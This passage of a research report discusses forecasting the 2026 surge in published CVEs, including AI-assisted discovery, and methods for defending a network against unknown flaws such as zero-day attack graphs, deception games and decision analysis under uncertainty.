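Gamblin treats 43,757 as FIRST's annual forecast and doesn't explain the difference from 59,427. The monthly figures may come from a separate model. Or somebody may have added up monthly medians, which can give far too low a total when busy months are common. Suppose each month has a 60% chance of 3,000 CVEs and a 40% chance of 6,000, independently of the others. The median for each month is 3,000, so the medians add up to 36,000, but a typical year would have about five busy months and a total of 51,000.

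Gamblin also gives an error of 30.6% for the same forecast, calculated differently. The 46.3% is the total gap divided by the forecast, whereas the 30.6% is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which divides each month's gap by the actual count and averages the four results.

Gamblin then made a new forecast of 65,632, which FIRST's June update rounded to 66,000. He used exponential smoothing, which extends a weighted average of past counts, with the most weight on recent ones. This method assumes that organisations will keep publishing much as they have been. He warned that the total could be considerably lower if GitHub and VulnCheck ran out of old flaws to number. Instead, new reports increased, and by autumn the daily rate was nearly three times what he had forecast.

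### Why the count grew

APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes the rise in CVEs to AI-assisted searching, backlogs, a growing number of GitHub advisories and the expansion of software. No published analysis seems to estimate how much each cause contributed to the 2026 rise, but the causes affected different organisations at different times.

Backlogs, mainly GitHub's old advisories, had their largest effect early in the year. By Gamblin's count, GitHub alone accounted for more than half of the growth from January to April. *The First CVE Wave* (2026), a summary of an analysis by VulnCheck, reports GitHub's explanation that the increase came from many reporters and projects. That rules out a single prolific reporter but not a backlog, because the old advisories could also come from many projects. A backlog can raise the count only until it is cleared.

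The number of organisations allowed to assign identifiers has also grown, from 144 in November 2020 to more than 500 by May 2026, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026). A new numbering organisation doesn't always add entries, because it may take over work that another used to do. MITRE, which maintains the CVE list, published 29% fewer CVEs from January to April than in the same months a year earlier, as more software makers numbered their own flaws. But Jericho reported that the yearly number of vulnerabilities rose by 6,130 when Patchstack and Wordfence joined in 2021, and that Patchstack was a noticeable cause. The next year the number fell by 591, so a forecaster who had treated the 2021 rise as a trend would have been badly wrong.

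The clearest signs of AI-assisted discovery are in large vendors' reports on their own products, where backlogs and new numbering organisations explain much less of the increase. *The First CVE Wave* reports that by mid-May, Chrome's CVEs were up 563% on the year before, VMware's 181% and Apache's 170%. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counts about 1,300 high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organisations in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Claude Mythos. Microsoft had averaged about 100 a month before June. Its September release covered 975 vulnerabilities and its October release 1,415, according to a Cisco Talos count in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026).

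Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck credits only 442 of the year's CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the total up to 9 November. This is consistent with VulnCheck's view that AI drives most of the growth, because many other researchers and companies search for vulnerabilities with AI tools, and a CVE's credits don't have to mention the tools used.

Growth in the amount of software can't explain why people are suddenly finding so many flaws in decades-old code, though it probably does add flaws. According to Talos, many of the flaws that AI models are finding are in such old code, and the models haven't discovered a new class of vulnerability. Talos therefore expects the surge in discoveries to peak. It compares the surge to the rise in discoveries of format string flaws, in which a program lets a user's text act as instructions for formatting its output. Researchers recognised these flaws as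 a new class in 2000, and discoveries rose until 2005 before declining.

The comparison with format string flaws is better evidence that reports will peak than of when they will. Format string flaws are a single kind of mistake, while AI models find many kinds, and each stronger model can search the same old code again. The repeated searches of Firefox in 2026 show how a new model can raise the count after an earlier one has finished.

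### More reports, but how many more attacks?

FIRST's June update and Google's September report seem to disagree about whether the surge made defenders' work harder. The June update found that almost none of the growth was "actionable" by Gamblin's KEV and EPSS test. Gamblin projected that from May to December GitHub would publish 7,773 CVEs, 47 of them actionable, and VulnCheck would publish 3,027, 22 of them actionable.

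These forecasts are for two organisations that mostly catalogue other people's software, and they use data that ended in April. They don't cover Microsoft's large autumn releases. An EPSS score is also a prediction, so someone could still attack a flaw with a low score.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers disclosures in general, and Greig reports that Google counted 5,045 in January and 10,740 in August. Exploited vulnerabilities averaged 17.6 a month (141 over eight months), up two thirds from 10.6 a month in 2025 (127 in all). Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) puts the growth at almost 100%, perhaps because its baseline is the same eight months of 2025.

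Other organisations get different answers, partly because they count different things. Cyber Daily reports figures from the security company Rapid7.

| Source | New vulnerabilities, year on year | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos | CVEs up 105% | Additions to the KEV catalogue up 37% |
| VulnCheck | CVEs more than doubled | Steady share of about 1.4% |
| Rapid7 | High-severity disclosures up from 4,268 to 8,539 | Confirmed cases down slightly, to 40 |

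A steady share of exploited flaws isn't reassuring when the total doubles, because the number exploited doubles too. Talos's figures are more encouraging, since they imply that KEV additions per CVE fell by about a third. The absolute numbers are also hard to compare. CyberScoop reports that VulnCheck counted 422 exploited flaws among those published in 2025, more than three times Google's total.

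FIRST and Google can both be right, because a hospital can safely give low priority to thousands of flaws in obscure software libraries while attackers exploit more flaws in products that matter to it. Google found that 14% of the exploited vulnerabilities affected edge and security appliances, the devices that protect an organisation's network or connect it to the internet.

In one such case, an AI agent from the company Hacktron AI found CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's software, without human help. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within seven. Google attributes this year's rise in exploitation mainly to such quick attacks on disclosed flaws, rather than to a large number of new zero-days. Even so, CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 attackers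 were equally likely to exploit flaws found by AI and other flaws.

It is too early to be sure how much of the later, larger wave attackers will exploit. According to VulnCheck, the median time between a CVE's publication and its exploitation was 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026. A November count would therefore miss many flaws published in October, even if attackers eventually exploited them. Evidence of exploitation also often surfaces long after disclosure, and the major AI search programs began only in April and May, according to The Next Web. Of the 1,415 Microsoft vulnerabilities in the October release, attackers had exploited one by the time Talos reported on it, a count that could still rise.

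### Forecasting attention to a single flaw

A defender may also want to know how much attention a particular CVE will get over the next week or two. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) tried to forecast "sightings" of individual CVEs in *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings*. A sighting may be new exploit code, a detection rule or a social media discussion, so it isn't necessarily an attack.

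SARIMAX can work well for forecasting the total number of CVEs, but it failed to forecast sightings of individual flaws. It usually needs 50 to 100 observations, and a newly published flaw may have only 10 to 15 days of data, with no sightings on most days and a burst on one or two. With seasonal patterns included, the model produced nonsensical forecasts. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy then removed the seasonal patterns, replaced each count *x* with log(*x* + 1), and added a severity score that their language model, VLAI, predicts from the flaw's description. The results improved slightly, but some forecasts still fell below zero, and some intervals spanned many orders of magnitude.

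If Larkspur's filename bug gets 30 sightings on the day its CVE appears, then 14, 6, 3 and 1 over the next four days, a straight line through these counts predicts about −10 sightings for the following day. Taking logarithms of the counts limits this problem but can make the forecast's interval extremely wide. For example, a forecast of 2 ± 3 on the log(*x* + 1) scale becomes a range from −0.6 to 147 sightings.

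Poisson regression did better. It is designed for counts and models the logarithm of the expected number, so its forecast can't be negative. It was most stable with weekly totals, but it was slow to respond when attention suddenly dropped. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy tested it on CVE-2025-59287 by withholding all sightings after 1 November 2025, and it predicted more sightings than there were.

For a flaw whose sightings have already peaked, they suggest a simple decay curve:

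sightings on day *t* = *a*e^(−*bt*) + *c*

Here *a* sets the height of the peak, *b* how fast attention fades, and *c* the level that remains. Larkspur's sightings roughly halve each day, so with *c* = 0 the curve predicts about one sighting for the next day. When sightings are still rising, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy use the S-shaped logistic curve instead. Their program can choose between the two curves by checking whether recent sightings are rising or falling, then forecast the next ten days.

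The decay curve was inadequate for CVE-2022-26134, an older flaw that people still sighted regularly, but the logistic curve handled its occasional bursts well. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy compare the methods using graphs of three CVEs but give no error scores, so the evidence for preferring one simple method to another is weak. They also count every type of sighting equally, so a forecast of 50 sightings for Larkspur could mean 50 attempted attacks or 50 people sharing the same blog post.

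## How can a network be tested against a vulnerability nobody can name?

Nobody can forecast sightings of a flaw before someone publishes it. The hospital can prepare before then by assuming that some of its software contains an unpublished flaw and working out how far an attacker could get by using it. To do this, it needs a map of the routes an attacker could take through its network.

### Attack graphs

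Suppose the hospital runs a website where patients can read their records. A web server takes requests from the internet and passes them to an application server, which checks the patient's login and fetches that patient's record from a database. A firewall blocks every other connection, so nobody on the internet can contact the application server or the database directly. An attacker wants to copy all the records.

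An attack graph maps the steps an attacker could take to reach a target, such as a hospital's database. Each step has preconditions, which must be true before he can take it, and postconditions, which become true afterwards. Suppose the hospital's web server has a known flaw that hasn't been patched. To exploit it, the attacker needs a connection to the web server, which anyone on the internet has. Afterwards he controls the web server and can connect from it to the application server. Nobody knows of a flaw there, so the path stops, and the graph shows the database as safe.

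*Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2016) describes two kinds of attack graph. In a state-based graph, each point represents the condition of the whole network, and just 30 yes-or-no facts produce over a billion possible conditions. A logical graph includes each fact and each exploit only once, so it stays manageable for larger networks, but it assumes that attackers never lose access they have gained. This assumption is reasonable in most cases.

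### Counting the flaws an attacker needs

Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2010) proposed adding hypothetical flaws to the graph, and *k-Zero Day Safety* (2013) describes the method in full. They call any flaw unknown to the defender a "zero-day" and assume the worst case, in which nobody can measure where such flaws are more likely. Any service that a machine offers over the network may therefore contain one. An attacker can exploit the flaw if the service is running and he can connect to it from a machine he already has access to. He then gains the service's rights on the new machine, and another hypothetical flaw may give him full control.

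On the hospital's network, everything now falls. The attacker takes the web server, then the application server, then the database. Almost any connected network would fail such a test, so Wang and colleagues count how many different flaws the attacker needs. For a target *a*:

*k*(*a*) = the minimum of *n*(*q*) over all attack routes *q* that reach *a*

Here *n*(*q*) is the number of distinct zero-day vulnerabilities on the route, and known flaws count as zero. Two exploits count as one if they use the same flaw, or if the second only raises the attacker's privileges on a machine where nothing isolates the service he has just taken over.

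If the hospital has patched the web server and its three machines run three different services, *k* is 3, so an attacker needs at least three unknown flaws to steal the records. If the web and application servers instead run the same software, an attacker can use one flaw to compromise both, and *k* is 2. The table shows how other single changes to the original network affect *k*.

| Change | What the attacker needs | *k* |
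|---|---|---|
| None | Flaws in web server, application server and database | 3 |
| Web and application servers share software | One shared flaw, one database flaw | 2 |
| Web server has a known, unpatched flaw | Flaws in application server and database | 2 |
| Application server stores a password for all the records | Flaws in web server and application server | 2 |
| The firewall may be flawed too | Flaws in firewall and database | 2 |
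| All three machines accept remote logins through one program | One flaw in that program | 1 |

Wang and colleagues treat a firewall as one more machine that may contain a flaw. A flaw in the hospital's only firewall would let the attacker connect straight to the database, so the original *k* of 3 holds only if that firewall has no flaw. Adding a second firewall of a different make behind the web server would bring *k* back to 3.

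The last row resembles the paper's own small example, in which two servers both run the login program SSH. A single SSH flaw was enough to take over both. Restricting who could connect to SSH on the first server raised *k* to 2. Neither server had a known flaw, so a vulnerability scanner would have rated both arrangements equally safe.

### Defences that don't raise *k*

Different software helped the hospital because the attacker had to pass through both servers. In one case study by Wang and colleagues, an attacker can reach the target through any of three web servers. Giving each one different software leaves *k* unchanged, since the attacker needs to break into only one.

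Adding a backup server can even make a network less secure. In another network, *k* was 2 before the owner added a backup, after which the attacker had to seize both the original server and the backup. The value stayed at 2 when the backup sat next to the original and ran the same software. It fell to 1 when the backup was in an area reachable through a known flaw and had a direct link to the original. It rose to 3 when the backup was behind an additional server with different software.

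A temporary repair can also make a network less secure. An administrator moves a server behind the main firewall because the server's own firewall has a known flaw. The move gives the server a new connection to another machine, which lowers *k* to 2. Wang and colleagues also give the earlier value as 2, but the routes they list use three different flaws, which is consistent with their statement that *k* fell by one.

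### What *k* doesn't measure

*k* doesn't measure how likely an attacker is to have the flaws he needs. Suppose he needs two flaws to breach one network and has a 1% chance of having each. If the chances are independent, the probability that he has both is 1 in 10,000. Another network requires three flaws, but its software is poorly written, and he has a 50% chance of having each. His probability of breaching it is 1 in 8, even though its *k* is higher. *k* also depends only on the route that needs the fewest flaws, so a network with one such route gets the same score as a network with fifty.

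Someone must also judge which services could share a flaw. If the web server, application server and database all use the library that contains Larkspur's filename bug, one exploit may compromise all three, even though they come from different vendors. In that case, a *k* counted as 3 should be 1.

No value of *k* is always high enough. Stuxnet, a worm that attacked industrial control systems, used four zero-days to spread. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring a larger *k* when more zero-days are available. By that reasoning, a network that was adequate in 2013 may need another barrier now that AI models find flaws cheaply. It is unknown how well *k* predicts real break-ins, because a field test would need detailed records of many networks and the attacks on them, which Wang and colleagues did not have.

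### The cost of computing *k*

To find *k* exactly, the original algorithm works backwards from the target and lists every combination of exploits that can reach it. A route with 20 steps and two options at each has 1,048,576 combinations. Wang and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every network.

A planner often needs to know only whether *k* is at least some small number, such as 3. A computer can check this by trying every set of one or two flaws. With 1,000 possible flaws, there are 499,500 pairs, which is manageable, but over eight trillion sets of five. The exact value of *k* is also easier to find when machines serve mainly as stepping stones and shared software is confined to small groups of machines.

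For very large networks, even building the complete graph may be impractical. In *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues build only the parts they need. They first check whether *k* reaches the required minimum, then estimate an upper limit for *k*, and calculate its exact value only if that limit is low enough. They report that the methods were fast and accurate in experiments.

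### One hypothetical flaw at a time

A network that attackers can already cross using known flaws has a *k* of zero, and the measure can't show which unknown flaw would make matters worse. *Cyber Deception against Zero-day Attacks* (Sayed, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) studies this situation on a network of 20 machines joined by 22 exploitable links. The defender places honeypots, decoys that catch an attacker who touches them, and the attacker chooses a route to one of three targets. The paper uses game theory to find a pair of strategies that neither side could improve on by changing its own strategy alone. Both strategies are partly random, so neither side can predict the other's choices.

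The researchers then add one link to represent an unknown flaw. The defender doesn't know about it and keeps the old strategy, while the attacker picks the best route on the new map. The increase in the attacker's expected gain measures the flaw's damage. They repeat this for each candidate link separately and rank the results. The gains below are in points, which depend on the values the researchers gave the machines.

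| Added link | Attacker's expected gain | Compared with no unknown flaw (153.43) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 6 to 7 | 398.70 | 2.6 times |
| Machine 5 to 7 | 370.26 | 2.4 times |
| Machine 3 to 7 | 345.20 | 2.2 times |
| Machine 16 to 17 | 326.52 | 2.1 times |
| Machine 12 to 17 (tenth) | 307.23 | 2.0 times |

The most damaging links opened several new routes or gave a shortcut close to a target, while some others made no difference. An extra honeypot on the most damaging link caught the attacker more often than one placed at random. Giving more weight to machines near the most damaging links and recalculating the defender's strategy also worked well, without an extra honeypot.

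This method would not help with the patched hospital network with a *k* of 3. No single flaw there is enough to reach the database, so every flaw would look harmless. Sayed and colleagues leave combinations of flaws to future work. Testing them would take a lot of computation, since even 300 candidate links form 44,850 pairs.

### Simulating an attacker with secret exploits

In both methods the map stays fixed during the attack. *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) instead simulates a contest in which the attacker and defender both act repeatedly. The attacker has some exploits the defender doesn't know about. Once he uses one and the defender discovers and analyses it, it becomes a known exploit, so the attacker has a reason to save his best ones. Both sides know what kinds of exploit are possible and how common each kind is, but only the attacker knows which exploits he has.

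The defender can't patch an unknown flaw, but she can respond to what the attacker does with it. Suppose the hospital's application server starts contacting the database far more often than usual. The simulator's anomaly detector, trained on normal traffic, may raise an alarm. The defender could restore the server from an earlier copy, but this would erase the work done since, and the alarm might be false. CyGym counts the jobs the machines complete, so a defender who keeps shutting them down scores poorly even if no attacker gets in.

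Lanier and Vorobeychik applied the simulator to Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign that US agencies say has been breaking into American infrastructure since at least mid-2021. The attacker and defender strategies they derived using game theory both tended to do better than simple rules.

CyGym's exploits come from the National Vulnerability Database, so its secret exploits resemble flaws that people have already found. That may be good enough for now, since Cisco Talos reported that the flaws AI found in 2026 didn't include a new class. But the simulator would be a poor guide to a new kind of attack.

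### Trying out changes to the network

A network administrator also needs to know what to change. *SPEAR* (Podder, Caglar and colleagues, 2025) uses planning software, which searches for a series of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. SPEAR gives the software the attacker's goal, so any plan it finds is an attack path. SPEAR then searches for changes to the network that would remove every attack path or leave only harder ones.

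The cost of a change is often hard to estimate in advance, so SPEAR offers several sets of changes that affect different parts of the network. The administrator can compare them, ask what would happen under other conditions, and choose the set that is easiest to carry out.

SPEAR also checks which machines can still communicate. Cutting the link between the hospital's web server and application server would stop the attack, but patients could no longer read their records. The administrator can then consider other changes, such as running different software on one of the servers. SPEAR takes its attack steps from descriptions of vulnerabilities, so to test an unknown flaw, the hospital would have to write its own description, such as "anyone who can connect to the application server can take control of it."

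Unlike a logical attack graph, SPEAR allows an attacker to lose access, for example when an exploit crashes the server the attacker was using. This is more realistic, but it makes attack paths harder to find. Podder and colleagues proved that a fast general method for finding them is unlikely to exist in their model, though checking ordinary connections remains easy. They rely on planning software that works well on many large problems in practice.

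### A satellite mission under attack

Ear, who recommends pairing what-if analysis with forecasts, also built a model that measures an attack by its effect on a mission. His example is a satellite service that lets two users communicate. It has 19 modules, such as the ground station's transmitter and the satellite's command computer. The mission depends on three chains of modules that pass on commands and two that pass on data. Ear assumes that breaking any module or channel in these chains disrupts the mission, so the mission's risk equals that of the weakest one.

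He starts with ten attack techniques. For each one, he multiplies the likelihood that the attacker has it by the likelihood that it works on a given module. For example, one technique abuses the trust between computers on the ground. There is a 38% likelihood that the attacker has it and a 33% likelihood that it works on the command module, so the combined likelihood is about 12.5%.

The model then lets the damage spread in three ways. A compromised module can send harmful commands to the next one, a compromised channel can carry false commands to the module at its end, and a compromised module can give the attacker use of its outgoing channels. If *L*(*v*) is the likelihood that module *v* is compromised, *u* is a module that sends to it and *e* is the channel between them, the update is:

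new *L*(*v*) = *L*(*v*) + (1 − *L*(*v*)) × [1 − (1 − *L*(*u*)) × (1 − *L*(*e*))]

For example, if *v* starts at 10%, *u* is at 20% and the channel is safe, *v* rises to 28%. The model repeats this step until the numbers stop changing. If *u* stays at 20%, *v* reaches 42% on the second pass and 90% on the tenth, because each pass adds the same danger again.

Before this spreading step, 16 of the 19 modules and 35 of the 36 channels were below Ear's limit of 10%. Afterwards all of them were above it, and every channel was close to 100%. Ear attributes this to the lack of defences in the model. The figures are best read as showing where an attack could spread with unlimited time and no response, not as the risk for a particular year. They still support his advice to protect modules that the mission doesn't use, since attackers can pass through them.

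A second algorithm chooses defences by removing every technique that exceeds the limit on its own at some module or channel. It then recalculates the spread and, if the mission is still above the limit, removes more. It removed eight of the ten techniques, which reduced the mission's risk to 4%. In a narrower version that left out modules the techniques couldn't attack directly, removing five was enough to reduce the risk to 8%. Ear says the algorithm may remove more techniques than necessary.

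He then picked four measures by hand from a US government catalogue to block the eight techniques:

- encryption and authentication on the radio links
- memory protection on the satellite's computer
- a block on unauthorised programs
- a rule that stops ordinary accounts from altering command files

Ear tested these measures on a physical testbed, with 15 modules fully built and four emulated. He recreated three incidents that his sources describe as attacks: the hijacking of a Czech satellite television channel in 2007, the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 satellite that cut off most US pagers, and malware that reached the International Space Station in 2008. All three attacks succeeded before he added the measures. Afterward, the television and Galaxy 4 attacks failed completely. In the space station attack, the intruder could still trick an operator into opening a malicious file but couldn't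 scan the network from there.

The test shows that the measures block these particular steps on this equipment. Ear had chosen the measures with the same three attacks in mind, so the result is weaker evidence about a fourth attack. The test also doesn't check the likelihoods, which are his own estimates, or the assumption that techniques succeed independently. Analysts can enter zero-days as extra techniques with estimated likelihoods, but the ten techniques in this test didn't include any.

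Some of the measures should still work against unknown flaws. For example, authentication on the radio link rejects a stranger's command before it can reach a flaw in the flight software.

### Which flaws should the analyst admit?

A fair objection is that the analyst decides the result by choosing which hypothetical flaws to include. Sayed and colleagues left out links that run straight from an entry point to a target because these would obviously be the most damaging, so their ranking omits the worst cases. Wang and colleagues include flaws in firewalls, but they count an attack by USB stick only if the analyst assumes the attacker starts with access to a machine. Including everything doesn't help either. Wang and colleagues point out that if every machine might have an insider, no network is safe against even one flaw, and no defence can improve the result.

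The analyst can vary the set of flaws and look for defences that help across the variations. Suppose the hospital's web and application servers share software, all three machines run the same operating system, and the network has one firewall. The table gives *k* for four options.

| Flaws admitted | No change | Different software on application server | Different operating system on database | Both changes |
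|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services only | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Services and firewall | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Services, firewall and operating systems | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

An analyst who considered only the services would buy different software for the application server, but that change makes no difference in the other two rows. Using a different operating system on the database helps only in the last row. In every row, making both changes is at least as good as making either one alone, though neither deals with the firewall.

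Sayed and colleagues use a more formal version of this approach, in which an imaginary opponent called "nature" chooses the flaw that hurts the defender most. They then look for the honeypot placement that does best against that choice. In their ranking, the ten most damaging links lead into only three machines, numbers 7, 13 and 17, so a defender could guard those three without knowing which of the ten flaws exists.

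The hospital could also move the records of former patients to a computer with no network connection. That would protect the records from every attack in the table, since those attacks all need a connection, but it wouldn't stop an employee from carrying a copy out on a USB stick.

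## How do forecasts and scenarios combine into a decision?

Whether a change to the hospital's network is worth its cost depends not just on how many flaws an attacker needs, but also on how often attackers are likely to get in through an unknown flaw and how much damage they would do. A forecast can estimate how often these break-ins will happen, and a what-if analysis can estimate the damage.

### One decision, three possible rates

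Suppose the hospital is considering segmentation, which means dividing its network with internal firewalls so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the others. The hospital's attack graph shows that an intruder could currently reach almost everything, and the planner estimates that such a breach would cost $10 million. With segmentation, the same intruder would reach much less, and the breach would cost an estimated $2 million. Segmentation costs $1 million a year.

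The planner doesn't know how often attackers succeed against such a hospital with a zero-day, here meaning a flaw that has no fix yet. Depending on which forecast she believes, the average is 0.1, 0.5 or 2 successful attacks a year. If attacks arrive independently at a steady average rate λ, the chance of at least one in a year is

*p* = 1 − e^(−λ)

For simplicity, she counts at most one breach a year. The expected cost in millions of dollars is then 10*p* without segmentation and 1 + 2*p* with it.

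| Successful attacks a year | Chance of at least one | Expected cost without segmentation | Expected cost with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 3.93 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 86% | 8.65 | 2.73 |

The two costs are equal when 10*p* = 1 + 2*p*, so *p* is 12.5% and the rate is about 0.13, or one successful attack every seven and a half years. The planner only has to judge whether the true rate is above or below that threshold, so she would make the same choice at a rate of 0.5 as at 2. The upper end of FIRST's interval for 2026 was almost four times the lower end. She could still decide with a similarly wide range for the attack rate if it ran from 0.2 to 0.8, but not if it ran from 0.05 to 0.2, because that range includes the threshold.

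The threshold depends on the other numbers, so she changes them to see how far it moves.

| Changed assumption | Chance of a breach at which segmentation starts to pay | Attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 0.13 |
| Segmentation costs $2 million | 25% | 0.29 |
| Half of all intruders also get through the internal firewalls | 25% | 0.29 |
| Both of the above | 50% | 0.69 |
| A breach costs $3 million, or $0.6 million with segmentation | 42% | 0.54 |

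At a rate of 0.5, segmentation is still worth its cost in the second and third rows but not in the last two. She would therefore do well to have the firewalls tested and get a firm price before arguing about the rate. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends sensitivity tests like this for all such models, because the best level of spending depends on assumptions rather than measurements.

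One of those assumptions is the hospital's attitude to risk. A 10% chance of losing $10 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $1 million. But if a $10 million loss would bankrupt a hospital, it could sensibly pay for segmentation even at the lowest rate.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

Even if the planner knew that the rate was 0.5, she couldn't tell whether a breach would happen this year. That uncertainty comes from chance and is called aleatory. Her uncertainty about the rate itself is epistemic, because it comes from a lack of knowledge. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, classify uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory otherwise.

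A single risk score mixes the two. Suppose the planner considers the three rates equally likely. Her average chance of a breach is then 45%, and her expected loss without segmentation is $4.5 million. A second hospital has long, reliable records showing that its rate is 0.6. Its chance of a breach is also 45%, so both hospitals get the same score.

The planner and the second hospital should react differently to a year without a breach. The second hospital's estimate stays at 45%, but the planner's falls because a quiet year is more likely if the rate is low. The chance of a quiet year is 90%, 61% or 14%, depending on the rate. She multiplies each rate's one-third probability by that chance and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives 55%, 37% and 8%. Her estimated chance of a breach next year is now 27%. It would have risen to 67% if there had been a breach.

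The difference is even larger for an insurer that covers 100 such hospitals. If all of them have a known rate of 0.6, the insurer can expect about 45 to have a breach. If all of them share the planner's unknown rate, the number will be near 10, 39 or 86, and covering more hospitals won't make it easier to guess which.

Kutej and Rass (2026) report in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* that many established methods still reduce uncertainty to a single probability, with no range and no visible assumptions. They reserve "ignorance" for the harder case where the analyst can't give even a plausible range because some outcomes or mechanisms are unknown.

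### Choosing without probabilities

A planner who won't assign probabilities to the rates can still use minimax regret. An option's regret at a given rate is how much more it costs than the cheapest option at that rate. The planner chooses the option with the smallest worst-case regret.

| Successful attacks a year | Regret without segmentation ($ million) | Regret with it ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
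| 0.1 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 2.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.92 | 0 |

The hospital should segment, because its regret from doing so would be at most $240,000. *A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography* (2026) applies the same rule to a defender who must choose between encryption methods without knowing the attacker's budget.

*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) explains why planners like minimax regret. The rule needs no probabilities, and it gives little weight to a disaster that would be about equally bad under every plan. If planners compared worst-case costs instead, a tiny difference between plans in that one disaster could determine their choice.

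Their main criticism is that an option nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose the hospital is also considering a monitoring service, which costs $0.3 million and limits the loss to $3.5 million. Then someone proposes extra backups, which cost $0.1 million and limit the loss to $4 million. The planner can ignore the option of doing nothing because it is worse than monitoring at every rate.

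| Option | Worst regret without backups on the list ($ million) | Worst regret with backups on the list ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | **0.56** | 0.71 |
| Monitoring | 0.60 | **0.60** |
| Extra backups | Not considered | 0.83 |

Under the rule, the planner chooses segmentation if the backups are off the list and monitoring if they are on it. A company selling the monitoring service could therefore win the contract by getting the backups added, a kind of gaming that Anderson and Zachary warn about. The choice also depends on which scenarios she includes. With only segmentation and monitoring on the list, lowering the highest rate from 2 to 1.5 would also switch the choice to monitoring. If the three original rates are equally likely, all three options have an expected cost of about $1.9 million, so she could reasonably choose on other grounds.

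Anderson and Zachary also describe a compromise in which the planner sets limits on the probabilities instead of exact values. In the original choice between segmentation and doing nothing, if she believes the lowest rate is less than 90% likely, segmentation has the lower expected cost however she divides the remaining probability between the other two rates.

### What is a better forecast worth?

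If the planner could learn the true rate before deciding, she would skip segmentation at the lowest rate and save $240,000. With three equally likely rates, that would happen a third of the time, so a perfect forecast of the rate is worth about $80,000 for this year's decision. An imperfect forecast is worth less. Whatever the probabilities, even a perfect forecast can't be worth more than $240,000, because segmenting never costs her more than that above the best choice.

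Information has no value for a decision it can't change. A quiet year lowers her chance of a breach to 27%, which is still above the 12.5% threshold, so she would segment anyway. It would take six quiet years in a row to bring the chance below the threshold, and only if the rate had stayed the same and the hospital had noticed every breach. The rate may well have changed. Google's monthly average of exploited flaws was about two thirds higher in the first eight months of 2026 than in 2025, so past quiet years are weak evidence about the next one.

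### The same calculation with more parts

A Bayesian network extends this calculation to many connected events. It is a diagram that links each event to its direct causes and gives the event a probability for every combination of them. In the hospital's case, the attack rate affects whether a breach occurs, and the breach and the segmentation together determine the cost. Software does the arithmetic when there are dozens of events.

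Muñoz-González and colleagues analyze a small company network where an attacker has a 79.9% chance of reaching the database server. An alarm showing that the attacker has taken the mail server raises this to 84.8%, by the same kind of update as after the quiet year. Patching the flaw that leads from the mail server to the database then lowers it to 24.2%. They estimated each exploit's chance of success by dividing a standard ease-of-exploitation rating by ten. They call such probabilities rough estimates, good enough for deciding what to repair first.

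Monte Carlo simulation replaces exact arithmetic with random trials. In each trial, the software picks one of the three rates, decides at random whether a breach occurs, draws a loss from a range such as $4 million to $20 million, and records the cost. After 10,000 trials, the planner can see the average cost and how often a year costs far more. The estimated chance of a breach will usually be within one percentage point of 45%, but that margin covers only sampling error, and more trials can't correct a wrong list of rates. She can also run the trials separately for each rate and report three results, which separates the effect of chance from her uncertainty about the rate.

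### Measured and judged inputs

*A Bayesian Network-Driven Zero Trust Model for Cyber Risk Quantification* (Abdelmagid, Ezell and McShane, 2026) uses a Bayesian network to estimate how much small and medium-sized US businesses would gain from "zero trust", an approach that checks every request for access, even from inside the network. In the model, the probability of a data breach falls from 71% at present levels of protection to 40% with all the controls.

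CySecTool is a program for choosing defences within a budget. *Optimal Security Hardening over a Probabilistic Attack Graph* (Buczkowski, Hankin and Malacaria, 2022) tested it on a utility company's industrial control system. The program multiplies the probabilities of the steps along each attack route, then finds the defences that give the most likely route the lowest possible probability. In the test, the most likely route had a probability of 0.27 with no defences, 0.05 with a cheap set and 0.005 with every defence.

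| Input | Small-business model | CySecTool |
|---|---|---|
| How common each attack is | Measured: shares of 1,486 recorded incidents | Partly measured: recorded examples of each technique, divided by ten |
| What attackers can reach | Measured: assets affected in the same incidents | Described by security engineers |
| Which controls are in use | Surveys, with guesses where data was missing | Taken from the real system |
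| How well controls work | Judged by the researchers | Judged by the analysts on a four-point scale |
| What controls cost | Not estimated | Judged by the analysts |

The small-business researchers had no panel of experts and suggest consulting one in future. Their measured inputs are shares of incidents, not yearly rates. Insiders caused 48% of the recorded incidents, so the model gives a business a 48% chance of an insider attack, but every business in the data had already had an incident. If a typical business has an incident every ten years, insiders cause one about every 21 years. The hospital's planner therefore can't use the 71% as her *p*.

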